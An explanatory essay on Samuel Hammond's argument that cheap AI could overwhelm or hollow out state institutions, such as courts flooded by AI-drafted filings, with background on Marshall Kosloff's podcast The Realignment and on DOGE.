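# Marshall Kosloff and Samuel Hammond on AI and the state

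## The podcast, the guest and the record of their conversations

The Realignment is an American podcast about politics and policy. Marshall Kosloff and Saagar Enjeti launched it in 2019 at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, and Kosloff now conducts nearly all its interviews. Samuel Hammond is chief economist and director of AI policy at the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank that works on technology and government. He argues that cheap, capable artificial intelligence will strain or replace institutions, such as courts and regulators, built around an earlier technology.

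Hammond borrows some terms from economics and political theory. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people at most intellectual work. State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions. A state whose legislature votes for a railway that never gets built is short of capacity. Leviathan is Thomas Hobbes's name for a state strong enough to keep order, and Hammond uses it for the state whose power AI calls into question. Transaction costs are the costs of finding partners, bargaining with them, monitoring them and enforcing the resulting agreements.

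The published listings of The Realignment contain no episode with Hammond between late November 2022 and May 27, 2025, or between December 2, 2025 and April 15, 2026, although Kosloff has spent years asking why American government struggles to do what it sets out to do, and FAI has sponsored his show. If the two have recorded a conversation for the show, it dates from before late November 2022, from the second half of 2025, or from after April 2026. That leaves little time during the years in which Hammond made his name on AI when they could have recorded one, so his views have to come from his own essays and from interviews with other hosts.

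The most likely time for a Hammond episode was the second half of 2023, just after he published "AI and Leviathan," his three essays on AI and state power. One directory lists every numbered episode of The Realignment from 358 to 437, released between April 6 and December 8 of that year, and each features someone other than Hammond. A second directory, which lists 623 episodes to the first one's 602, shows the same guests from late July to mid-September. The listings also show no Hammond episode in the months after he published "Ninety-five Theses on AI" in 2024. Kosloff released unnumbered extras in both years, mostly question-and-answer sessions with Enjeti for subscribers, but none has Hammond's name on it.

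### Kosloff and government that works

The Hudson Institute took on both founders as media fellows. Enjeti had a master's degree in security studies from Georgetown and was co-hosting *Rising*, a political program on Hill TV. Kosloff had studied political science at the University of Oregon and worked as a researcher for *Firing Line with Margaret Hoover*, a PBS interview program, according to Hudson's *Hudson Announces Launch of New Podcast and Media Fellows*. He has since held several jobs at once. When Russia invaded Ukraine, he was an executive producer at the technology company On Deck, according to the hosts of the Oregon Bridge Podcast, who are old college friends of his. He later hosted *Arsenal of Democracy*, a Hudson podcast on defense, and *Horns of a Dilemma*, a national-security podcast at the University of Texas.

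In its early years, the show mostly covered how the two parties were changing. In the spring of 2023, after more than 350 episodes, Kosloff recorded a short program announcing a "Part II" of The Realignment. He wanted to go beyond describing realignments and set out what should be done about them.

Much of what followed concerned the abundance agenda, a program for making housing, energy and infrastructure plentiful by removing whatever keeps them scarce. In June 2024 Kosloff discussed the agenda's rise and the need for greater state capacity with Steven Teles, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins and a senior fellow at the Niskanen Center, another Washington think tank. By October they had recorded an 86-minute episode of The Realignment titled "Why We Embraced the Abundance Agenda," so Kosloff openly supported the agenda by then. The same month he was master of ceremonies at a conference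 on abundance in Washington, where climate protesters stormed the stage.

He also had Jennifer Pahlka, a former US deputy chief technology officer, on the show twice to explain why government handles technology badly. In February 2025 Marc Dunkelman, a fellow at Brown University, came on to discuss why the country can no longer finish big projects. He argued that progressives have historically swung between concentrating power to get things done and dispersing it to protect individuals and local communities, with each swing provoking the next. In April 2026 Hannah Garden-Monheit, a former official at the Federal Trade Commission, described her interviews with 45 veterans of the Biden administration about their struggles with state capacity.

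According to the summary of that last episode of *The Realignment*, Kosloff believes that better "central casting" would help illustrate successful governance. He seems to mean that voters need recognizable people to associate with a government that works. That fits an essay he published two months before the episode in *The States Forum Journal*, "The Missing Liberal Story," where he called a compelling story liberalism's most urgent task. In January 2026, he and Saikat Chakrabarti, who runs the policy group New Consensus, discussed why politics must do more than make the motor-vehicle office run better when the public mood is anti-establishment.

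Kosloff approaches state capacity as a political question about laws, coalitions and public faith, while Hammond starts from the technology. Hammond argues that an agency could reform its hiring and procurement and still be outmatched, because the people and companies it deals with have changed faster than it has. The two approaches are compatible, but they would lead to different questions, and it would be a mistake to read Hammond's concerns into Kosloff's interviews about permits and housing.

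### Hammond's path to FAI, and FAI's place on the show

Hammond came to AI from economics and social policy. He directed social policy at the Niskanen Center, where he is still a senior fellow. He was also an economist for the Canadian government, specializing in regional development, and a graduate research fellow at George Mason University's free-market Mercatus Center. He studied economics at Saint Mary's University and then, for his master's, at George Mason and Carleton, according to his staff biography, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Samuel Hammond* (2026).

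Hammond's interest in AI predates his job title. He was still at Niskanen when he gave a podcast interview of more than three hours, From the New World's *Samuel Hammond*, which covered AI, bureaucracy, industrial policy, religion and Canada. He had already written in his newsletter, *Second Best*, about how strongly *The Singularity Is Near* affected him as a child. In that book, the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that machine intelligence would overtake human intelligence by the middle of this century.

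In 2020 Kosloff announced a partnership with FAI, which was called the Lincoln Network until 2023. From April 27, 2023 until at least September 2024, the episode notes of The Realignment routinely linked to FAI's announcement of its new name, whatever the episode's subject. In December 2023 FAI flew the show to the Reagan Defense Forum, a gathering of defense officials and contractors in California, where Kosloff interviewed two executives with ties to the data company Palantir. The following year he moderated panels at FAI's conference, Reboot 2024, and released two of them as episodes. In a program that ran in its feed in July 2024, The Realignment was introduced as "sponsored by FAI." In March 2025 an interview with George P. Bush, the former Texas land commissioner, went out under the heading "FAI Presents."

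Guests from FAI have included Jon Askonas, a politics professor and senior fellow there, who spent an hour with Kosloff in February 2025 discussing the technology agenda of the American right, including what smartphones do to families and how Silicon Valley's move rightward was changing conservatism. Teles, Pahlka and Brink Lindsey, all from Hammond's former employer, Niskanen, have also been guests on The Realignment or its later seasons. By the winter of 2025–26, Kosloff was using the show notes to recruit undergraduates for Niskanen's summer institute.

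If an episode with Hammond does turn up, the sponsorship will matter in judging it, because Kosloff would be interviewing a sponsor's employee. Otherwise, the sponsorship makes it likely that Kosloff knows Hammond's work, but it is not evidence that he agrees with it.

### What Kosloff asked other people about AI

Kosloff has discussed AI with a fair number of guests, most often in connection with war and China. Paul Scharre, a defense analyst who writes on military AI, appeared in March 2023. A month later Jacob Helberg, a member of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, argued on The Realignment that American investors should not be funding Chinese AI. That November Gilman Louie, who runs the investment fund America's Frontier Fund, talked about out-innovating China in AI, energy and manufacturing and, according to the episode page, about how a society balances the promise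 of such technologies against the peril. John Brennan of Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI models, followed in December.

A smaller group of interviews was about the economy. In The Realignment's *Timothy B. Lee*, in May 2023, the journalist argued against the idea that AI will cause mass unemployment. That July, Megan Reiss, a former Senate adviser who founded the company SolidIntel, explained how AI might ease supply chain problems. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute was more hopeful in October. He blames the slow growth since the 1970s on a loss of nerve as well as bad policy, and sees AI as one way to end it. AI also came up toward the end of the January 2026 conversation with Lindsey, as one of the challenges facing a liberal capitalism that he thinks is already losing its legitimacy.

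These summaries list topics and seldom separate the host's questions from the guest's opinions, so they are poor evidence of Kosloff's own views on AI, though better evidence of which topics he considered worth an hour-long episode.

Two of the military conversations come close to Hammond's subject. In March 2024 the retired admiral James Stavridis and the novelist Elliot Ackerman discussed *2054*, their novel about AI and biotechnology, set in a world order that nation-states share with powerful corporations. The episode of The Realignment lasts 26 minutes, less than half the show's usual length. In January 2026 the guest was George Dougherty, who wrote a book on robotics and warfare. He expects AI to make precise weapons universal and says lethality could increase between a hundredfold and a thousandfold. He also thinks small states and armed groups are adapting faster than the United States.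 If that is right, a technology that great powers paid to develop is eroding their advantage over weaker opponents. Hammond expects something similar inside a country, between a government and its own citizens.

None of these episodes is mainly about the domestic version of the question, whether a court, a tax office or a regulator can keep control once everyone it deals with has capable AI. Kosloff has covered related topics separately. In August 2023 Sohrab Ahmari, the editor of *Compact*, talked about private companies as a source of tyranny. That November the philosopher John Gray came on The Realignment to discuss *The New Leviathans*, arguing that only Hobbes's kind of realism makes sense of the 2020s. Hammond's own Leviathan essays appeared within months of that episode, but Gray's examples were Ukraine, Gaza and the Pacific, and the episode's summary does not mention AI.

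### Where Hammond has made the case aloud

Kosloff's catalog has no conversation with Hammond about AI and the state, but other hosts have recorded one. The most direct is *AI and State Capacity*, episode 369 of the Tech Policy Podcast, which covers the "AI and Leviathan" essays and whether government institutions can cope with the disruption. The podcast belongs to TechFreedom, a technology-policy group. Kosloff was a guest on an earlier episode, *The Realignment* (2021), where he discussed how the Republican Party and the big technology companies were adapting, or failing to adapt, to political change. In April 2024 he interviewed Corbin Barthold, TechFreedom's internet policy counsel, about the proposed TikTok ban on his own podcast, also called The Realignment. The notes to that interview link to episode 371 of Barthold's podcast.

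The longest discussion of the economics is probably *Samuel Hammond on AGI and Institutional Disruption*, from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. Hammond spends the first half hour on whether AGI is close and how learning systems work. He reaches transaction costs after 55 minutes and Leviathan after 70, and then claims that AI will decrease state power. This order largely follows the structure of his argument. His political forecast depends on his economic one, and both depend on AI becoming very capable fairly soon, so a listener who doubts the first half hour has less reason to accept the rest.

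Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, has published a full transcript of its own interview with Samuel Hammond. In it, he discusses what happens when automated filings flood courts and regulators, and when a government can enforce its existing laws almost perfectly.

Hammond also spoke with Pahlka, a repeat guest on Kosloff's podcast, at a conference in San Francisco. In the recording, *How to Build State Capacity*, the two spend the opening minutes discussing whether the left and right really disagree about state capacity. The moderator then asks whether AI will make the debate obsolete.

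## How cheap AI could shift power away from the state

In three essays published between August 23 and September 11, 2023, Hammond explained why he thinks AI could overwhelm the state. The notes to his October interview on the economics podcast Macro Musings (2023) list the essays by their original subtitles, "The Institutional Economics of an Intelligence Explosion," "Preparing for Regime Change" and "A Timeline of Our Techno-Feudalist Future." He writes more about what happens to governments once nearly everyone can use AI than about what AI might do directly, such as taking jobs or escaping control.

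### The x-ray glasses

Hammond opens the first part of *AI and Leviathan* (2023) with a thought experiment in which everyone can one day buy cheap glasses that see through walls and clothing, including in old photographs and videos. The glasses do some good, since you might spot a lump on a friend's thyroid in time to treat it. But they also end privacy, without anyone picking a lock or hacking a computer. People had built their homes and habits on the assumption that walls are opaque, which is no longer true.

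People could change their norms and stop caring about nudity, or protect themselves with lead underwear and shielded walls. Or the state could ban the glasses and build an inspectorate to catch anyone still wearing them. Hammond doesn't think everyone could agree to leave the glasses off. In what economists call a prisoner's dilemma, each person gains from owning a pair whatever the others do, so everyone ends up with one, including people who would have preferred a world without them.

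Hammond says the glasses are almost a literal description of AI. Researchers have already reconstructed people's poses from disturbances in a Wi-Fi signal, and other systems identify people by their walk or recover typed text from the sound of the keys. In his interview with the Future of Life Institute, transcribed in The Cognitive Revolution's *AGI and Institutional Disruption*, he explained why this ability is so general. Developers train a model by reducing its cross-entropy loss, a measure of how badly its predictions fit the data. Randomness in the data sets a floor on that loss, and any loss above the floor comes from patterns the model hasn't found yet. A big enough model with enough data will therefore tend to find whatever patterns exist. It can also find them in old recordings, so software written ten years from now could recover a password from a video call made today.

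Even an accurate lie detector can be unreliable when lies are rare. Hammond said in the interview that existing systems detect deception from video with more than 95 percent accuracy. At 95 percent, if one answer in a hundred is a lie, a detector checking 10,000 answers would catch 95 of the 100 lies but also flag 495 honest answers, so only about one flag in six would be correct. A court shouldn't rely on flags that are wrong this often, although an employer might.

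Hammond expects dangerous misuse of such tools to be rare, but he thinks a few abusers can still lead to stricter rules for everyone. He calls this the minority rule, a term he takes from the writer Nassim Taleb. For example, fewer than 2 percent of Americans have a peanut allergy, yet many shared spaces ban peanuts. After nineteen hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people in 2001, airports made screening much stricter for every passenger, because guards can't tell in advance which passengers are dangerous. Hammond thinks the country overreacted. Fear of flying plausibly caused 1,600 extra road deaths in the following year, and the security measures remained after the fear faded.

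Airports can control who comes in, but safety in a park or a small shop depends mostly on other people's goodwill. If AI makes the occasional bad actor much more dangerous, more places may start to control entry as airports do. This depends on whether attack stays easier than defense. Hammond admits it might not, and that AI could make security nearly invisible again, with cameras replacing pat-downs.

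### What printing did to England

Hammond's historical precedent is the English Civil War. The printing press was about two centuries old by then, but he argues that the war came just as printed output took off. Cheap print let Puritans and other dissenters find one another and organize against the Church while Parliament was challenging the Crown. Within a few years, the conflict led to mass violence and the execution of the king.

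His dates for the collapse of legal controls on the press need correcting. He gives 1643, and in the October interview he gave around 1634, but censorship relaxed in 1641, when the Long Parliament abolished the Star Chamber, according to Nuttall's *Newspapers and Their Advertisements in the Commonwealth*. War broke out the next year. By 1643 Parliament was bringing licensing back, and Milton wrote *Areopagitica* in protest.

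The correct date supports Hammond's argument, because it puts the surge in printing before the fighting. Printers produced 2,177 items in 1641, more than in any earlier year, as Clegg (2009) notes in *The end of censorship*. One was a pamphlet by Katherine Chidley, a London seamstress, attacking a well-known preacher. Nevitt (2025) writes in *Charles I at his absolutist worst* that she took advantage of the recent collapse in censorship.

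But the same date weakens the claim that printing caused the war. English printers had been at work since 1476. In 1641, after the king had lost control of Parliament, Parliament dismantled his censorship, and then the pamphlets came. Many of them reproduced speeches and satires of a kind that had circulated in manuscript in the 1620s, so print seems to have widened an existing quarrel. The episode is decent evidence that a cheap medium can speed up a conflict once the authorities have lost control, but much weaker evidence that the medium causes them to lose it.

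A second problem with the analogy is that, by Hammond's own account, printing ultimately drove the consolidation of the modern nation-state. If AI followed the same course, a period of disorder would lead to stronger governments, but he predicts nearly the opposite for the United States.

### Transaction costs and the taxi commissions

Hammond expects a different outcome this time because of transaction costs. In the second part of *AI and Leviathan*, he starts with the economist Ronald Coase, who asked why companies exist when people could hire each other by contract for every task. Coase answered that contracting is expensive, so a company does a job itself when that costs less than finding an outsider, haggling and checking the work. Hammond applies this to government. Polluters and their neighbors could in theory negotiate over who may dirty the air, but there are too many of them, so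 the state taxes the polluters. If AI makes searching, bargaining and monitoring cheap, some of the state's jobs lose their justification.

Hammond uses taxis as an example in the third part of *AI and Leviathan*. City commissions used to limit entry to the trade and enforce quality through licenses and exams. Then smartphones let Uber and Lyft match riders directly with drivers, quote prices without haggling, and enforce quality through ratings. Hammond calls this a regime change in miniature, using "regime change" to mean the replacement of one set of governing institutions by another, whether in a single industry or a whole country. By his figures, taxis' share of trips in New York fell from about 90 percent to about 10 percent in five years.

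New York is an awkward example because its public regulator survived and expanded its role. The platforms took over matching, pricing and much of the disciplining of drivers, but the city's Taxi and Limousine Commission licenses Uber's drivers as well as taxi drivers, and in 2018 the city capped the number of app-based cars.

Hammond would apply the same model to food safety. A government inspector may visit a farm once every few years with a checklist, whereas cameras could monitor it all day and a private underwriter could sell certification to farms that pass. This might well catch more problems, but the underwriter would depend on the farms for its income, as credit-rating agencies before 2008 depended on the banks whose mortgage securities they rated.

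Cheaper monitoring can also make governments bigger, and Hammond himself cites evidence for this. The economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso studied the US federal bureaucracy from 1817 to 1905, using differences in when railroads and telegraph lines reached each place. They found that the bureaucracy grew as politicians became better able to watch distant officials. Coase had allowed for this in 1937. An invention can reduce both the cost of running an organization and the cost of dealing with outsiders, and whether organizations grow or shrink depends on which cost falls further. AI should reduce both, so the theory alone isn't enough to predict whether governments will grow or shrink.

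Hammond gives two further reasons to think that liberal governments will lose power. The first is that constitutional rights bind the state more tightly than they bind companies. The Fifth Amendment bars the government from forcing a suspect to incriminate himself, but most private organizations face no such limit. Federal law does restrict employers' use of lie detectors, but he thinks the law becomes unenforceable once a hidden recording of someone's face is enough to detect a lie. The second reason is that companies adopt AI faster than government agencies do. Neither reason applies to China, where he expects AI to strengthen the government.

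### Surveillance, collapse or private government

Hammond places liberal democracy in what the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson call the narrow corridor. If society is too weak, the state becomes despotic, and if the state is too weak, it can't protect anyone. AI could push a country out of the corridor in either direction, toward a surveillance state with a social credit system, which he calls the AI Leviathan, or toward the breakup of the state. He contrasts Switzerland, which is very decentralized but orderly, with Afghanistan, where a weak state left room for the Taliban to supply their own order.

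Hammond expects that if American government barely changes, private platforms and communities will take over the functions of a weakened state. He calls this techno-feudalism. He imagines that by the 2040s, company towns will scan every arriving car for contraband, test waste water for engineered pathogens and bring down unauthorized drones, while militias rob people in the countryside. He told the Future of Life Institute that he means the term descriptively and that some people would prefer this world.

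Others use the term "techno-feudalism" for the present. Brad Littlejohn, in *The Rise of Techno-feudalism*, applies it to the current political situation, and the economist Yanis Varoufakis used it as the title of a 2023 book. The sociologist Burrows (2026) sees *The Sovereign Individual*, by James Dale Davidson and William Rees-Mogg, as a forerunner. In his reading, the book anticipated and advocated an AI industry aligned with both concentrated private ownership and state procurement, which does not suggest that the state would wither away.

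Gus Docker, who conducted the Future of Life Institute interview, noted in defense of private rule that a shopper who dislikes Walmart's rules can go to Target. Hammond agreed, and said choice is what separates the liberal model from China's. But he also said that insurance markets break down once insurers can tell who is risky, because the safe customers leave for cheaper cover and the rest pay more. He expects AI to sort neighborhoods and workplaces in a similar way. If every good town scores someone as a bad risk, the right to leave does little to help that person.

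A similar doubt applies to Hammond's later suggestion, in the interview with Forethought, that the United Arab Emirates previews government after scarcity. When the host asked about the country's guest workers, Hammond replied that conditions there were better than in neighboring countries.

Hammond again described a path between these outcomes on June 12, 2025, in the Center for Humane Technology's *The Narrow Path*. He said some kind of surveillance state is probably inevitable, so the question is what limits it has and who governs it. In 2023 he had presented the surveillance state as one of two outcomes to avoid. By 2025 he seems to have thought that every path involves some surveillance, and that safeguards distinguish the good one. He wants a constrained Leviathan, a strong but limited government that uses AI itself. He thought getting there would take something like DOGE, the Trump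 administration's government-efficiency project, because it was free of the usual political constraints, although he called its record mixed.

### The forecasts for 2024 to 2027

Hammond attached dates to his default scenario, and its first period has about a year left. He predicted that news organizations and Hollywood would be the first to fight AI. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023, and Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney in June 2025. The forecast was fairly safe, since Hollywood's writers were already on strike, partly over AI, when he made it. He also predicted that open platforms would restrict access, and within weeks he cited Reddit and Stack Overflow as examples. He was right that science would start to accelerate.

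He expected the vast majority of online content to be synthetic within a few years. This prediction is hard to score because he didn't say whether to count pages, words or hours of video, or whether to include everything already online.

His forecast of a global rush to nationalize computing and telecommunications infrastructure looks too strong. In June 2025, he himself described China putting about a trillion yuan into data centers for its technology companies and the United States restricting exports of its best chips. Those are subsidies and trade controls, and the companies still own the machines.

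He also predicted that AI agents would leak onto the internet as intelligent malware and remind experts of the Morris worm, which badly disrupted the early internet in 1988. There have been serious incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* lists an OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, another at RubyGems in May 2026, and a breach of an Australian government health portal in June 2026. These support his worry about AI and security, but a breach of one portal is much smaller than a worm that spreads across the network.

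Hammond predicted that AI would automate a lot of paperwork and compliance, with an economic effect like the downsizing of the late 1990s. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, argued in July 2026 that AI had not materially raised US unemployment, although the company's chief executive had warned of rates between 10 and 20 percent (Fortune, 2026). Researchers from Yale's Budget Lab, writing for Brookings, found that the share of workers in jobs highly exposed to AI had stayed remarkably steady since ChatGPT's release.

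That doesn't refute Hammond, because the downsizing he chose as his comparison happened during a boom, when overall unemployment was falling to about 4 percent. A similar effect today would be easier to see in particular groups than in the overall rate. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, put unemployment among recent graduates at 5.6 percent in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years, and sees some evidence that AI is part of the reason. A modest version of what Hammond described may therefore be happening, concentrated among the young.

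None of these results tests his main claim, because he doesn't expect New Deal-era agencies to start breaking down until 2032 to 2035.

### Timothy B. Lee's objection

In May 2023, three months before Hammond's first essay, Kosloff discussed a case against this kind of forecast with the journalist Timothy B. Lee on The Realignment. They talked about how little software had changed the physical world in the 2010s and why the same might be true of AI.

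Lee had made the argument at length a few weeks earlier, in *Why I'm not worried about AI causing mass unemployment* (2023). He revisited the investor Marc Andreessen's 2011 claim that software was eating the world and listed the successful internet startups founded since 2009. Many were social networks and messaging apps in markets that technology companies already dominated. The startups that took on physical industries mostly struggled. WeWork failed to remake commercial real estate, and Airbnb won only a modest share of lodging. People still went to much the same schools and hospitals. Lee thought AI would run into the same limits, because Boston Dynamics' humanoid robot crushed whatever it picked up in 2023 and many customers will pay extra to deal with a person.

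Lee also calls ride hailing a marginal improvement on taxis, while Hammond treats it as a regime change. Both can be right, because a ride can be only slightly better even as the power to set fares and dismiss drivers moves from a commission to a company. Lee's list is a stronger objection to Hammond's argument, because if the internet transformed taxis but left schools and hospitals mostly unchanged, taxis may be an exception.

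The essays contain no reply to Lee by name, but Hammond answered much of this in October 2023. He and Lee hold surprisingly similar views on jobs. Hammond told Docker that human wants are unlimited and that people will keep paying for particular humans, just as they still watch human chess players. He and Lee disagree about robots. Hammond expects one general model to learn to control robots of many shapes, and he pointed to a robot dog that had trained for the equivalent of 10,000 years in simulation. He still didn't expect general-purpose robots until the late 2030s, though he said they might come sooner.

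The economist Brad DeLong has since said that Lee deserves a victory lap. A host of a Slow Boring podcast disagrees, complaining that economists rely too heavily on the 250 years since the Industrial Revolution. But employment figures can't settle Hammond's question. Lee expects AI to have its largest effects in information work, which includes much of what a government does, such as assessing taxes, reviewing applications and deciding claims. By his argument, a tax office is much more exposed to AI than plumbers are. He makes an exception for judges, because people want rulings from a human whose reasoning they can follow. On this point Hammond does contradict him, because he expects many disputes to go to private AI arbitrators instead.

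### Whether AI strengthens states more

In Hammond's examples, the same technology toppled some governments and reinforced others. Social media helped bring down weak Arab states in 2011, and China responded by tightening its control of the internet. The outcome depended in large part on what each government could already do. Contributors to Lawfare expect AI to make institutions differ more between countries for related reasons, including how much each economy relies on the work AI changes.

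By 2025 Hammond was giving the two dangers more equal weight. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025), which he wrote with Justin Bullock and Seb Krier, argues that AGI could produce a "despotic Leviathan" through better surveillance and control, or an "absent Leviathan" as the state loses legitimacy to private groups that have AGI. The two could also occur together, for example in a government that watches its citizens closely but can't approve a drug on time.

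The despotic version is worth taking seriously in a democracy too. The constitutional limits that Hammond relies on are easy to get around when an agency can buy data it is not allowed to collect, and American agencies already buy location data from commercial brokers. Officials can also use AI to replace people who might have refused an order. In an interview Zershaaneh Qureshi wrote up, Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, says that checks and balances evolved to work at human speed and that a small elite with a vast AI workforce might bypass them.

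Much depends on whether the best AI is cheap and widely available. A government would have to police millions of people if they could all run it, but would need to pressure only a few companies if they controlled it. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* recounts how Anthropic clashed with the Pentagon in early 2026, and how President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth took formal action against the company on February 27. Dean Ball, a colleague of Hammond's at FAI, discussed the clash that March in a Hoover Institution interview (2026), which also covered the blurred line between public and private power. The clash showed that the federal government could still put pressure on a leading AI company. But a few officials can decide to do that, whereas the functions Hammond expects the state to lose depend on thousands of employees doing routine work well.

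## Why government may fail to keep up

People often deal with an agency by sending it a document, such as an application, a complaint or a comment on a draft rule. Writing one used to take hours or a lawyer's fee, which limited how many people filed. AI removes most of that time and expense, but an official still has to read, check and answer each document. In his third *AI and Leviathan* essay, on the Foundation for American Innovation's site, Hammond predicts that between 2032 and 2035 some regulators will suffer "de facto Denial of Service attacks." A denial-of-service attack sends a website so many requests that it can't answer the real ones. An agency could be overwhelmed without any attacker if thousands of people each had a sensible reason to file.

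### How a backlog builds

Here is an example with invented numbers. A benefits office receives 1,000 appeals a month and its reviewers can decide 1,100, so it keeps up. Then claimants start using AI, and appeals double to 2,000 a month. The backlog grows by 900 a month and reaches 10,800 after a year, when a new appeal will wait almost ten months for a decision. After two years, the wait is almost 20 months.

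Suppose the office then buys AI that makes its reviewers 50 percent faster. They now decide 1,650 appeals a month, and the backlog still grows by 350. The AI would have to make them 82 percent faster to stop the backlog growing. If appeals had risen by only a tenth, there would have been no backlog. An agency can therefore look healthy until shortly before it is in serious trouble.

### The surge in federal courts

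The best evidence so far comes from federal civil courts. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) examined more than 4.5 million cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. For almost two decades, about 11 percent involved someone without a lawyer. By fiscal 2025 the share was 16.8 percent, and the number of such cases had risen from an average of 23,210 to 41,490. Nearly all the growth came from plaintiffs without lawyers. It was concentrated in areas like civil rights and consumer credit, where much of the work is writing a clear account of what happened, and there was almost none in patent and securities cases.

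Shah and Levy also ran an AI detector on 1,600 complaints, including some by lawyers. It flagged one of the 800 filed from 2019 to 2022 and 18 percent of those from early 2026. They don't claim to have proved that AI caused the surge, because everyone got the tools at once, leaving no comparison group. But if something else caused it, it would be quite a coincidence that such a long plateau ended just after ChatGPT appeared. *The New Pro Se* (2026) finds nearly the same rise in about 2.8 million filings. It also finds that complaints flagged as AI-written were more likely to come from first-time filers, so a few habitual litigants are unlikely to explain the whole rise.

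Hammond expected AI-assisted lawsuits to overwhelm the courts in the 2030s. The surge has come early, but the courts haven't broken down. They closed more than 4,000 of the self-represented cases filed in the second quarter of 2025 within 180 days, about twice the earlier average, and cases took no longer than before. But the work within cases has grown. Motions, responses, orders and other docket entries in the first 180 days rose 158 percent per court. Since only Congress can add judges, the courts are probably either working faster or giving each filing less attention, and neither can go on indefinitely. One judge, quoted in GigaLaw's *AI-Generated Legal Filings Creating Burdens for Court System*, called the problem "an existential threat to the federal courts."

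An increase in court cases is less of a problem if the new cases deserve a hearing. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* points out that the data could be a sign that AI is helping people get to court without a lawyer, though Shah and Levy don't draw that conclusion. Shah and Levy's figures give this some support. Quarterly settlements rose from about 390 to more than 900, and the mix of outcomes barely changed, so the new cases look about as strong as the old ones. *The New Pro Se* is less encouraging because it finds more dismissals and no better chance of winning.

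Arbel (2025) thinks courts should stop fighting litigants' use of AI and use it themselves to handle more cases. Shah and Levy note that judicial guidance currently bars federal judges from drafting opinions with AI. They suggest relaxing that rule, or even creating a lower court that sorts the simplest cases mostly with AI. Such a court would be a public alternative to the private AI arbitrators Hammond expects.

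Evidence from other public bodies is thinner. Agencies received floods of comments on draft rules before ChatGPT existed. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments sent to the Federal Communications Commission about net neutrality in 2017 were fake. The commission could sort those comments in bulk, because an agency has to answer arguments and doesn't count votes, but each benefits claim needs its own decision.

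Some agencies have started using AI to do some of their work. Asia Times' *Ready or not, AI government is already here* reports that the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing, plans to automate a million hours of work a year after losing nearly 40 percent of its staff. That is roughly the working time of 500 people. The agency that runs Medicare is using AI in a program that critics call a bounty on denying care. Schneier on Security's *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* points out that the same software could be set to approve necessary care as fast as possible.

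### When the state can enforce every law

An agency that automates its work to clear a backlog may also become able to catch nearly everyone who breaks a rule. Hammond argued on Forethought's *ForeCast* (2026) that perfect enforcement of existing laws would be "effectively totalitarian."

Legislators set penalties on the assumption that most offenders get away with it. A driver who briefly exceeds the speed limit five times a day and gets a $100 ticket every two years would pay an average of $50 a year. If cameras caught every instance, he would owe $182,500 a year for the same driving. The legislature would have to cut the fine to less than three cents to keep his costs the same. Some laws survive only because hardly anyone enforces them. A government with a complete record of everyone's violations could also punish whomever it disliked.

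Automated evidence can also be hard to challenge. Schneier on Security's *AI and Microdirectives* describes how courts have found serious flaws in breathalyzers and their software, yet defendants struggle to access the devices or the code. According to the essay, AI is likely to widen the range of laws that can be enforced this way.

This could happen even if agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission can enforce only a sliver of their rules, as Hammond forecasts, because some laws are much easier to enforce than others. A camera can measure speed, while proving that a merger harms competition takes months of argument against well-paid lawyers. The state could become strict about small offenses by ordinary people but ineffective against large companies. Preventing that would require rewriting many old laws, and Hammond doubts that American government can reform itself quickly.

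### Software and the Estonian model

Hammond wants officials to use AI inside government and wants government to give up functions that AI has made obsolete, as he wrote in the second essay on the Foundation for American Innovation's site. His interest in rebuilding the state around software dates from 2015, when he moved to Washington and wrote an essay on Uber and Estonia, as he recalls in *DOGEmaxing* (2025). His libertarian friends hoped to shrink government by cutting taxes and underfunding its services. Hammond thought this would backfire, because borrowing makes programs feel cheap to voters and badly run services need more spending and regulation to make up for their failures. He proposed using software to make core services work well first, which would then leave room for private alternatives.

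Estonia has built much of what he has in mind. Margetts and Naumann (2017), in *Government as a Platform*, describe three layers developed from 1999 onward: a data exchange called X-Road that lets agencies share records, a digital identity that more than 90 percent of the population has, and online portals through which citizens reach services. According to Statecraft's *How to Digitize the Government*, nobody has to give the government the same information twice, and people can see each time an official looks at their data.

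In his interview with Forethought, Hammond discussed this as "government-as-API." An API, or application programming interface, is a fixed way for one program to request something from another. APIs would help with part of the overload. If a benefits office can get an applicant's wages directly from the tax authority, its staff no longer need to read and verify uploaded documents, which AI can produce in large numbers. APIs would help much less with a lawsuit, where the two sides disagree about what happened.

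Estonia also had an unusual start. In remarks published by openparliament.ca, the digital-government specialist David Eaves said the country had very few services and almost no infrastructure after the Soviets left. It built its state from scratch just as the web was emerging, and had too little money to copy what richer countries had done. The United States would have to replace systems that millions of people depend on while keeping them running. Hammond expects high-trust countries with ministerial governments to manage sweeping reforms, while American reforms are held up by judicial review, the Senate filibuster, procurement and union protests.

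### What DOGE did

Donald Trump announced the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) in November 2024 and chose Elon Musk to lead it. In *DOGEmaxing*, published on January 28, 2025, eight days after the inauguration, Hammond wrote that his 2015 strategy finally seemed to be coming to fruition.

DOGE took over the US Digital Service, a team of technologists that Jennifer Pahlka had helped found. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, said on a Lawfare podcast that one of DOGE's first acts was to dismantle that service and its sister team 18F, the parts of government closest to Silicon Valley's best practices. Sahil Lavingia, a startup founder, joined DOGE at the Department of Veterans Affairs. His plan, which Moynihan quotes in *What DOGE gets wrong about tech and government*, was for software to fill the gaps if half the staff took a buyout. Instead he found himself surrounded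 by people who loved their jobs.

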